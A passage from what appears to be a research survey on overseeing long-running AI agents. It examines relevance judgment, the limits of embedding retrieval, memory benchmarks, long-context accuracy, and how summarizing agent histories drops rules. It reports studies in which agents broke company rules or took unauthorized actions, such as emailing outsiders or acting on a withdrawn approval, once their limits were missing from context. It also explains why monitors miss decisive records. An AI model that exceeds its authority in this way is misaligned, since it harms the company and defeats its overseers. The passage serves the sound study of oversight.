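3. The model chooses a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in.
4. A coding agent uses the notes and the structure to answer the question.

The running example is the novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. A cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. Only someone who has also read the captain's log, in which he plans to tie his hands to the wheel, can tell that the corpse is the captain. The second reading lets R3CON make this connection. A second reading could help with V in the same way, because "the arrangement from the 19th" looks unimportant until the overseer has a note about an exemption granted that day.

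On CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, R3CON answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 51% for the best of nine other systems using mostly the same small open model. Without the two rounds of notes, its score fell to 53%. On a second benchmark, Loong, it scored 37%, compared with 29% for the best alternative, but on Loong's legal cases it tied at 24%.

So a program can compute relevance to a given task well enough to make a large difference, but these scores are far too low for an overseer that must not miss a withdrawn permission. They don't show the best a program could do, because R3CON ran on a small model and the questions often required more than finding the right passages. The computation the method needs also grows quickly with the size of the store, though only polynomially. With 1,000 records, the second round puts 999 notes beside each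 record, so the model has to process 999,000 notes for one email.

Theologitis and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for the idea that relevance emerges through interaction, but they don't address the paper's claim that no algorithm can capture the process. Their results don't refute that claim, because a person gives R3CON its question, but they do count against the stronger claim that the pessimist needs.

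### What would follow for people and machines

If Jaeger and colleagues are right that only living things can fully judge relevance, oversight would still be possible, because people are living things. But people read too slowly to review everything a long-running agent produces.

The natural compromise is for a machine to pick a short list of records and a person to judge them, but on this argument the machine can't be trusted to pick the list. If the list contains R and E but not V, the person will approve the email, even if they can judge relevance in a way that no computation can, because they never see V.

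The argument would also apply to the agent the overseer is watching. An agent has to judge relevance constantly to choose its next step, and agents now complete tasks that take people several working days. If imitation is good enough for that, it might be good enough for oversight too. The comparison is imperfect because the measured tasks are self-contained, which makes them closer to small worlds than a company's affairs are. An agent can also do useful work for weeks without needing the one record an overseer must not miss.

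### If people's judgment is a computation

Computationalists hold that thinking is a form of computation. Many also accept the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people's mental abilities must be ones they can exercise in a realistic amount of time with their limited brains (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018, *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*).

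One formal version of the thesis requires that every mental ability take at most polynomial time. Van de Pol and colleagues prefer a looser version, which allows problems that are hard in general but easy when the input has a helpful structure. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but it is almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle and still fairly easy if only a few lie inside it.

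The optimist can argue that people judge relevance at least well enough to run companies. If their thinking is computation and has to be tractable, then some tractable procedure already judges relevance about as well as people do. The pessimist's third premise would then be false if the standard is ordinary human reliability, though it might still be true under a stricter standard.

The difficulty is that nobody knows what the procedure is, and finding it may be intractable. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, studied the theory that people rely on a toolbox of simple heuristics suited to their environment. They modeled each heuristic as a short series of checks, with a default answer if none of them applies. For outside emails, it might be:

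1. If there is no exemption for the recipient, refuse.
2. If someone has withdrawn the exemption, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Another heuristic of the same kind selects which one to use, perhaps one for emails and another for payments. The toolbox's score is the proportion of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action:

score = (situations with a satisfactory action) / (all situations)

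Using a toolbox like this takes almost no effort. Choosing the right checks is the hard part. With ten possible actions and 40 kinds of event to check for, there are about 6 × 10^86 possible toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Large numbers alone don't prove that a search is hard, but Rich and colleagues also proved that finding a toolbox with a given minimum score is NP-hard. It remains so under several conditions that seem as if they should help:

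- Someone guarantees that a good enough toolbox exists.
- The environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time, and the search starts from a toolbox that worked before the change.
- There are only two possible actions, and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation.

An overseer that can only approve or refuse is in the last position. Always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time, so this version is hard only if the overseer must be right more often than that. The result about slow change is the most discouraging, because one new kind of record could require the designers to rebuild the whole toolbox, and small repairs may never produce a good one.

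*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to two other theories that make thinking easy by assuming that evolution supplied the right mental equipment. In both cases, producing the equipment was intractable. Evolution could easily produce a mind that searches through every option, but that mind would take far too long to make decisions. Overseers face a similar trade-off. An overseer that reads everything is simple to design but takes a lot of work to run. Reading only a few records would reduce that work, but an overseer that does this may be very hard to design.

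Learning from examples doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that thinking is computation and assumes an engineer who has perfect samples of human behavior and can use any learning method. It proves that producing a program that acts like a person even somewhat better than chance is still NP-hard, and concludes that human-level AI is extremely unlikely within the next few decades.

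That conclusion goes further than the proof. The theorem rules out a method that works for every pattern of behavior the engineer might have to learn, but human behavior may be one of the easier patterns, like cities on a circle. An overseer also only has to judge particular kinds of action, not act like a person in every situation.

The same caution applies to the toolbox results. Rich and colleagues accept that the hard cases may never arise in practice, but they think anyone who relies on this should say which features of the real world make the problem easier. In the 2020 paper, they guess that the world is somehow "friendly" and that people tend to face tasks they can solve.

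Unlike evolution, which had to work with the environment as it was, a company can make its records easier to search. Rich and colleagues note that finding a heuristic that works is not hard when you can also choose the task and the environment. For example, if the company required every withdrawal to name the recipient whose exemption it cancels, a simple search for the law firm would find V along with R and E.

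## How memory systems retrieve context

Most memory systems for agents search by similarity of meaning instead of exact words, because few companies write their records with a later search in mind. Since this shortcut is common, it is a good test of the pessimist's third premise, that no shortcut reliably picks out the decisive records. Similarity search works well when a record resembles the planned action, but badly when the connection depends on something neither text mentions. A model that reads the whole store doesn't need the shortcut, but its accuracy tends to fall as the text gets longer.

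### From records to vectors

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, describe the standard way to search with them. For an overseer, it would work like this:

1. When a record arrives, the system computes its vector and stores it in an index.
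2. When the agent plans an action, the system turns a description of the action into a vector too. This vector is the query.
3. The system computes the dot product of the query with each stored vector, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.
4. The *k* records with the highest dot products go into the context window. The designer chooses *k* beforehand.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the planned email to the law firm has the vector (0.8, 0.6). With invented vectors for the records, the ranking could come out like this:

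| Record | Vector | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| E (the exemption) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| R (the ban) | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| A lunch order | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| V (the withdrawal) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

If *k* is 2, the overseer sees E and R and wrongly approves the email. V comes last because "The arrangement from the 19th has ended" mentions neither email nor the law firm. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the ranking works the same way.

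Some systems score more than similarity. The best-known early rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues simulated a small town whose characters ran on a language model. They scored each of a character's memories as:

score = recency + importance + similarity

Recency falls steadily with the time since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by a language model, and similarity compares the vectors. The system rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. For the email, the scores might be:

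| Record | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (day 19) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| R (day 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Lunch order (day 33) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| V (day 30) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |

V gets some points for recency but still ranks last. Even with the highest possible importance rating, it would score only 1.7 and rank third. It is unlikely to get that rating because the sentence omits what the arrangement was. The recency term also lowers the scores of rules that rarely come up. A ban that nobody has needed for a month will have a recency score near zero when someone needs it.

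Later systems organize their memories more elaborately, but retrieval still begins with the current request. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compares several of their designs. Mem0 indexes facts, entities and relationships, MemoryBank adds the user's state to the query, and MIRIX first selects which type of memory to search.

### Combinations that no query can return

A verdict can depend on several records together, so the search has to return the right combination. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that for vectors with a given number of dimensions, some combinations of records can never outscore all the other records by a clear margin, whatever the query.

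The smallest example has four records with one number each. R is 1, E is 2, V is 3 and the lunch order is 4. The query is also a single number. A positive query scores larger numbers higher, so V and the lunch order rank first, while a negative query ranks R and E first. Four records make six pairs, and no query can return the other four, which include R and V. Giving the records different numbers can change which two pairs are possible, but never allows more than two.

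Vectors with more numbers allow more combinations. Most systems give all vectors the same magnitude, so with two numbers per record, the four records lie on a circle. Only neighbors on the circle can rank first together, so only four of the six pairs are possible. Three numbers per record are enough for all six.

In general, suppose a store has *n* records and every combination of *k* must be able to rank first by a clear margin. Then the number of entries in each vector, *d*, has to satisfy:

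*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible combinations, and γ (gamma) is half the required gap between the lowest score inside a combination and the highest score outside it. Each combination needs its own query vector, and the gap forces these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere, and the limit depends on *d*.

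With γ at 0.1, a store of 1,000 records needs at least 23 numbers per vector for a search to be able to return any combination of ten records, and at least 135 for any combination of 100. Embedding models commonly produce vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers. The bound starts to matter for tasks like web search, because returning any 1,000 out of a million documents would take at least 3,296 numbers per vector.

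Real systems might need more than these minimums. Weller and colleagues also used a computer to adjust the vectors directly, with no text to represent, to try to make every possible pair of records able to rank as the top two results. With 45 numbers per vector, this stopped working at 626 records. A curve fitted to their results suggests that 1,024 numbers would handle about four million records.

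Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, they proved that the vector length needed for the best achievable margin grows only in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of records stored and *k* is the number that matter. If three records matter, going from a store of 1,000 to a million roughly doubles the required length. They also found that a different training objective reached a positive margin with much shorter vectors, so some of the difficulty in the earlier experiment came from how the computer searched for vectors. For a company with thousands of records, of which three matter, vector length is very unlikely to be the obstacle.

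### The LIMIT test

Embedding models can still fail to retrieve combinations of documents that their vectors have enough dimensions to represent. To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two people do. The answers all come from the same 46 people, paired in almost every possible way.

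The table gives the share of correct people that each method placed in its top 2 and top 100.

| Method | Top 2 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever, the best model with one vector per text | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, with several vectors per text | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25, which matches words | 85.7% | 93.6% |

BM25 did so well because the question and the description use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", in a smaller version of the test with only the 46 people, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models. A search for "email" would have the same trouble finding a record that says "correspondence".

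Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. A model that reads the texts directly doesn't have to represent each one as a single vector.

The 46 descriptions could in principle fit into vectors of only 12 numbers, so vector length doesn't explain why models that use thousands of numbers per vector did so badly. Wikum and colleagues looked for the cause on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the stored vectors unchanged and calculated the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal queries found at least 95% of the right documents. The queries that real models produced rarely found more than half, and often less than a quarter.

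Training on examples didn't fix this. One model learned LIMIT's training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right answers to new ones. A trained model with several vectors per text found 99.8%, perhaps because it can match individual words in the question to words in the description.

Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial search task that a small network could do perfectly but a broad class of learning methods could not learn in a practical amount of time. Like Rich and colleagues' proof about toolboxes of heuristics, this result concerns worst cases. The results on the 20 datasets are evidence that current query models also fall well short on ordinary searches.

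### When the decisive record looks unrelated

LIMIT's questions name the thing to look for, but *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where nothing in the request points to the record that matters. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, dozens of conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy should change the answer because macarons contain almond flour, but only someone who knows the recipe can see the connection.

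Similarly, suppose an agent's memory store contains a record from day 8 that reads "Annex B lists our Munich staff by home address," and the law firm is in Texas. European data-protection law may restrict sending those addresses to the United States, but a search for the law firm and its email address would probably rank the record very low.

The InMind benchmark has 125 tasks like the macaron request. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered them with different kinds of access to the user's earlier statements.

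| How the model got the needed fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Already in the context window | 84.0% |
| From a short profile that was always in the window | 68.8% |
| From the best simple similarity search | 16.0% |
| From the best of six dedicated memory systems | 14.4% |

The memory systems still held the facts. When the user asked about a fact directly, for example about allergies, they could answer up to 100% of the time. When the user asked the indirect question, the needed fact reached the context window in at most 12% of cases. A company that tests its overseer's memory by quizzing it about known rules could therefore greatly overestimate how often those rules will come up when they matter.

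GPT-5-mini also graded the answers, though grading errors are unlikely to account for a 68-point gap. The choice of tasks matters more. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded 700 because the fact too obviously resembled the question. InMind therefore measures how badly search performs when the fact doesn't resemble the question, but not how often that happens in real work.

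A model can miss relevant context even when the whole record is in its window. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler connections, such as when a user says they want to avoid distractions before an exam and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26% with the whole conversation in its window, compared with 72% on ordinary questions about the conversation. GPT-4o scored 21% with the whole conversation and 12% to 17% with various kinds of retrieval. These models are old now, and a wish to avoid distractions is less clear-cut than an allergy. But they had to notice the needed fact among hundreds of other remarks, while the InMind control showed the model that fact by itself.

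Search can also miss a record that resembles the question when other records resemble it more. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a system that had stored a user's count of bird species as 27 and later as 32. When asked about the count, it retrieved 27 but not 32. An overseer that finds E but not V makes the same mistake. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a woman sends postcards to a teacher only from her hometown, but the search returned a vaguer memory about "certain visits to places". The model then answered "maybe" when the right answer was no.

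Looser retrieval criteria bring in more useful records, but also more that do harm. *PersistBench* (2026) tested several similarity cutoffs for retrieving memories. Stricter cutoffs reduced both inappropriate uses of personal information and flattery based on it, but they also made the assistant miss memories it needed.

Most memory benchmarks reward a system for finding information that helps with a request. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), for instance, an agent has to fill in missing details of a tool call from earlier conversations. If it can't find a detail, it can at least notice that the detail is missing. An overseer is often looking for a reason to stop an action that already seems complete, with no visible gap to prompt further searching.

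### Other ways to choose

Designers have tried several alternatives to a single search. Each is based on a different assumption about relevance, so each would need something different to catch V.

| Method | What it assumes | What it would need to catch V |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | Each result, or the model's own knowledge, suggests what to look for next | A search for the date in E |
| Always-visible profile | A model can tell what will matter when it first arrives | A line in the profile for V |
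| Learned curation | What mattered in training will matter again | Training in which a missed withdrawal counted as failure |
| Explicit belief state | A new record's effect is clear when it arrives | An entry for the exemption that V can change |
| Reading the whole store | A model will notice what matters once it sees it | Room for the whole store in the window |

**Repeated search** did poorly on InMind. A-RAG could plan its own searches, read the results and try again up to fifteen times, but it answered only 4.8% or 7.2% of the questions correctly, depending on the embedding model. In another of the benchmark's examples, a cat owner asks about using lilies as a centerpiece. To find the record about the cat, the model must first think of the danger lilies pose to cats and then search for pets. The law-firm email is easier because of the date in E. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini would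 probably think of more dangers to check, but it would still have to decide when it had checked enough.

**An always-visible profile** did much better. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a file of no more than 200 lines, and the whole file went into the context window before every question. MemoryOS, one of the six memory systems, also keeps a visible profile, but it scored no more than 14.4% because the needed facts rarely got into the profile. So a profile helps only if it contains the right facts. R is an obvious choice because it is a standing constraint, but the note about Munich looks like a minor detail on day 8. A profile with limited space also has to drop some facts as the job goes on.

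**Learned curation** trains a model to choose which context to keep. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (Li, Lyu et al., 2026) pairs a large model that carries out the task with a small one, ContextCurator, that rewrites the large model's working notes at every step. The small model gets a reward only if the large one completes the task, so it learns which details are worth keeping.

This raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's success rate on WebArena, a set of website tasks, from 36.4% to 41.2%. The rate rose from 10% to 33% on map tasks but fell slightly on shopping and Reddit tasks. On a search benchmark, success rose from 53.9% to 57.1% while the large model read about a seventh as much text.

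A reward that depends only on finishing the job could be dangerous for oversight. An agent whose notes leave out the ban on outside email will send the draft and finish the job, so training will favor leaving out the ban. Designers would have to count a forbidden action as a failure, which requires someone to know already which actions are forbidden in the training cases.

**An explicit belief state** records what the agent thinks is true now, so it doesn't have to work this out again from its history. In Luo, Jiang and colleagues' *Beyond Memory* (2026), a model lists the people and things involved in the task, their current condition, how they are related, and what it still has to find out or achieve. After each action, the model proposes changes to the belief state, and a separate check looks for contradictions. For the law firm, V would change the exemption's entry from "in force" to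 "withdrawn" on day 30, and the overseer could read that entry on day 34.

The method beat five alternatives on all four benchmarks with each of three recent models. On a test of diagnosing software failures, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.7-Plus from 24% to 39%, though it used about five times as many tokens. When Luo and colleagues removed the consistency check, accuracy fell to 31%, so writing beliefs down isn't enough by itself.

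The belief state keeps only what could affect whether an action is possible, how to judge its result, or whether the agent reaches its goal. If the goal is to get the draft to the law firm, the note about Munich might be left out. An overseer could keep its own belief state with a different goal, such as keeping the company within its rules and the law, but it would still have to recognize on day 8 that a list of home addresses might matter later.

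### Reading the whole store

Reading everything avoids guessing beforehand what will matter, but models have often used long texts badly. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured this with 15 office-type tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages. It kept each task the same but increased the surrounding information from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000.

| Information to read | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
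|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| 256,000 tokens | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Claude's context window held only 200,000 tokens, which explains some of its drop in the last row. But Gemini's held over a million, and its accuracy also fell sharply. Zeng and colleagues saw agents forget earlier instructions, get details slightly wrong and stop exploring too soon. Stopping too soon is a particular worry for an overseer, because the amount the agents read leveled off while the relevant information kept growing.

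Those results are for the models of early 2026, and newer ones do much better. Kimi-K2-Thinking completed 31% of the tasks, averaged over all the lengths. In October, Luo and colleagues reported that its successor, Kimi K3, completed 70% using its full history and no special memory system. The GLM series improved from 35% to 63% over the same period. Accuracy still generally declined with length, but with the belief-state method it stayed broadly stable between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens. At the longest setting, that method scored 11 to 16 points above the best alternative.

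One of those alternatives, PACE, varies how much detail it gives about past events by how relevant they seem to the next action. It scored 25 to 28 points lower on LOCA-bench than leaving the history unchanged, although it was competitive on two other benchmarks. This is good evidence for the pessimist's view that a plausible guess about relevance can be worse than no guess. It also supports reading everything when the text fits.

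Accuracy at a million tokens has varied widely between models. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared scores on MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out the right passage from several similar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro could both accept a million tokens, but at that length Claude scored 76% and Gemini 24.5%.

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, which it released in June, stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Mythos 5, a model of the same class, has encouraging but uneven scores on GraphWalks, which asks a model to trace connections through a long list of links. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports that Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million when it had to follow links outward from a starting point, but that it scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find what linked directly to a given point.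 Handling the law-firm email requires a short version of the harder task, because V cancels E and E is an exception to R.

Real records are also messier than lists of links. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* benchmark has models piece together answers from long, fragmented medical records, which is closer to an overseer's job. The highest pass rate is 43.9%, for Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark tests medical reasoning as well as reading, so models that failed may have found the information they needed but misunderstood it. An overseer can reach the wrong verdict either by missing information or by misunderstanding it.

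Whether an overseer can read everything depends on what the store contains. If the contracts agent has 5,000 records averaging 40 tokens each, the whole store is 200,000 tokens and fits easily in a million-token context window. The overseer then doesn't need retrieval, and will have V in context when it judges the email. The full transcript of the run that Pilditch and colleagues reviewed is about thirteen times the size of that window, so an overseer would have to rely on notes or a summary.

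## How summarizing drops the records that matter

An agent whose history has outgrown its context window usually has to continue from a summary. The model writing the summary has to predict what later steps will need, whereas a search can use the agent's current task to decide what to look for. In experiments, summaries often leave out rules that the agent still has to follow. Designers can prevent most of that loss with little effort by keeping rules outside the summary, but this doesn't help with a record whose importance nobody recognized when it arrived.

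### Guessing what later steps will need

In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), Woolford and Suzuki call a summary "a prediction about the session's future needs". Suppose the harness compacts the contracts agent's history on day 31, while the agent is comparing suppliers' prices. The ban on outside email (R) has not come up for weeks, and the exemption (E) and its withdrawal (V) seem settled. A summary that omitted all three would still describe the current work well, but when the manager asked for the email on day 34, the agent would see no reason to refuse. A summary that kept R and E but dropped the vaguely worded V would be just as bad and harder to catch, because the agent could cite a real exemption.

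Woolford and Suzuki found a loss of this kind in an ordinary coding session. A user asked why text copied from a terminal window contained stray line breaks. The agent settled on a solution but stated that decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarizer does not see. The first compaction came before the agent had built anything. Afterward, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original solution was impossible.

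The researchers reran the session many times from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With the default summary, it kept to its plan about half as often as with the researchers' own method, which preserves every user message word for word and lets the agent search the full history. They chose this session because it had gone wrong, so the results don't show how common such losses are.

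In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can finish a task from a summary of its earlier work. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway, and replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent then had to finish in no more actions than the original run had needed. With 12 models as summarizers, it succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. The limit on actions is strict, so some failed runs may have needed only a few more steps.

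The results also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. On web research tasks, the agent finished 53% of the time when compaction came a quarter of the way through, but only 35% when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, success rose from 64% to 86% with the same delay. A coding agent's progress is mostly in its files, which compaction doesn't change, while a research agent's findings exist only in its history. A rule that someone mentions once in conversation also exists only in the history.

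Training a model to write better summaries is hard for a related reason. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the reward comes at the end of the task, while the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries. The reward is therefore a noisy measure of each summary's quality.

### What happens to rules

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects rules. The paper opens with an example very close to the law-firm case. An agent refuses to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer because company policy forbids it. After compaction removes the policy from its context, the agent gets the same request and sends the draft.

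In each test session, the agent received a rule, worked through a series of harmless tasks, and then got a request that it could not carry out without breaking the rule. Chen ran nine such scenarios three times on each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, such as an email to an outside address.

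No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When the models had never received a rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

The damage depended heavily on the kind of rule.

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
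| Write emails only in English | 67 points |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 points |
| Do not send status reports by email | 43 points |
| Buy nothing that costs over $100 | 43 points |
| Deploy only in the approved region | 33 points |
| Do not delete production data | 14 points |
| Do not read secret access keys | 10 points |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 points |
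| Do not turn off audit logging | 0 points |

Violations rose by an average of 50 points for the first five rules, which are specific to an organization, and by 6 for the last four, which are general safety norms. Models often refuse to break general norms even if nobody tells them not to, because they learned to refuse in training. But emailing a law firm is wrong only if the company forbids it. A safety test that covers only obviously harmful actions could therefore miss most of the problem.

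To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen had a judge model examine 405 compacted histories from five of the models. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 histories that still contained it, but broke it 38% of the time in the 315 that had lost it. Chen also tested GLM-5.1 with a long, uncompacted history, and it never broke the rule. With a summary that lacked the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

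The summaries in these tests were very short, which makes losses more likely. Chen found that summaries kept the rule 88% of the time when allowed 300 words, but only 23% of the time at 15 words. A real harness can usually allow more than 15 words, so the 30% figure may be too high for a single compaction. But long jobs go through several compactions. Violations reached 78% after four rounds, and the agent run that Pilditch and colleagues reviewed had eight compactions.

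Chen then tested whether the summarizer or the agent was responsible by having each of three models continue from summaries that each of the three had written. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke one of the organization-specific rules.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
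| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

There is good evidence for Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer, but not for the claim that they don't depend on the agent. No agent did badly with GLM's summaries, and GLM itself broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. But when Claude and DeepSeek both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules about a third as often. With only 15 episodes in each cell, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. A company that wants fewer violations would still do better to change the summarizer first.

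### Shortening without losing the limits

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a shorter history from the effect of a missing rule. They tested five models in simulated workplaces where the agent always had a permitted way to finish a legitimate task. At some point, the agent also gained access to a tool that let it exceed its authority. In one case, the agent was supposed to prepare a rollback to an earlier software version, then wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out.

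In four of these workplaces, they compared three versions of the agent's history, with 100 runs of each.

| What the agent could see | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the limits on its authority | 0% |
| A summary that left out those limits | 87% |

A shorter history did no harm as long as it kept the limits. The 87% comes from workplaces that had already produced high rates; across all ten workplaces in an earlier part of the study, the rate was 62%. Ying and colleagues left the limits out on purpose, so the experiment shows how agents behave after such a loss, but not how often real summarizers cause one.

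Another of their experiments suggests why a loss can go unnoticed. Agents that could not see the limits took no unauthorized actions when they had no tool for taking them, but took them in 55% of runs when they had one. The contracts agent could likewise lose R on day 10 and behave perfectly until someone asked it to email an outsider. Keeping the limits in view did not fully prevent violations in this experiment either. Agents that could see them still exceeded their authority in 9% of the runs where they had a tool for doing so.

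Ying and colleagues think limits disappear from summaries because people and models describe progress in positive terms, such as what the agent has finished and what it should do next. A limit usually says what not to do or when to stop, and a summary can make sense without it.

### How many rules survive

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked for the same losses in real work. They took 44 coding sessions in which a person steered an agent and the harness compacted the history at least once. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied at the time, and checked each against the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of them.

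Loss rates differed widely between kinds of constraint. The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as an order to leave part of the code alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out much of what it was building by rereading its files, whereas an instruction to keep away from something leaves no trace in them. Not every loss would have led to a mistake, because the judge counted a constraint as lost even if the remaining work was unlikely to involve it.

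The losses also build up over repeated summaries. In a programming benchmark, the task rules prohibited copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that was not original. The first summary omitted about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth omitted nearly two, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. The model writes each summary partly from the previous one, so an omitted rule stays missing unless someone repeats it. Two of the models scored about the same however often the harness summarized their histories, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice the missing rules.

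Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a far lower survival rate of 17% in *Lost in Context Compaction*, but most of their tests were harder than an ordinary coding session. They placed a single constraint in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, and built some of these histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, an average of 128 in the chat version. A summarizer could easily mistake one early sentence in such a mixture for a leftover from a finished discussion.

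The length of the history and the choice of summarizer also affected how many constraints were kept. With histories of 10,000 tokens, the best summarizers kept about 90% of the constraints on one dataset. Most of the summarizers were small open models. The one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

Artificial histories are only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software fixes, using the unaltered histories of the agents that worked on them. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Weaker models probably account for some of the remaining gap. In Salle and colleagues' programming benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. The mix of constraints also matters, since over a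 third of those in the real sessions were feature requirements, which summarizers tend to keep.

Neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate, so a company would have to measure its own. It would learn more from the rate for prohibitions than from the overall average.

### Permissions that outlive their limits

A summary can also keep a permission and lose whatever restricted it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open models simulated office and coding jobs, with a separate ledger of what they were allowed to do. In one job, a man named Ben Mehta approved a change at the first step and withdrew it at the third. The agent's summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, which corresponds to V in the law-firm case. Chu had an agent continue from that summary four times, and it made the change in two of those runs.

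Such errors were rare. Chu found false permissions in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and false restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed the errors checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Errors seem particularly likely after someone withdraws an approval, which had happened before 18 of the 42 false permissions that Chu traced. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral filler, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11.

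An agent that works from a summary is unlikely to notice such errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the agent cannot tell which entries report actual events and which the summarizer inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary.

Memory systems have a similar problem when they merge many conversations into short notes. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that reads "The user lives in Seattle". If the user said so, an agent may update the user's profile. If the claim came from somebody else's document, the agent should ask first. But a memory system might write the same note in both cases.

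Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but the user had endorsed it in only one. They tried seven sets of instructions for writing notes with each of seven models, for 49 combinations in all. In 48 of them, the model wrote some unendorsed claims as if the user had endorsed them. In the other, the model avoided the mistake only because it kept none of the unendorsed claims.

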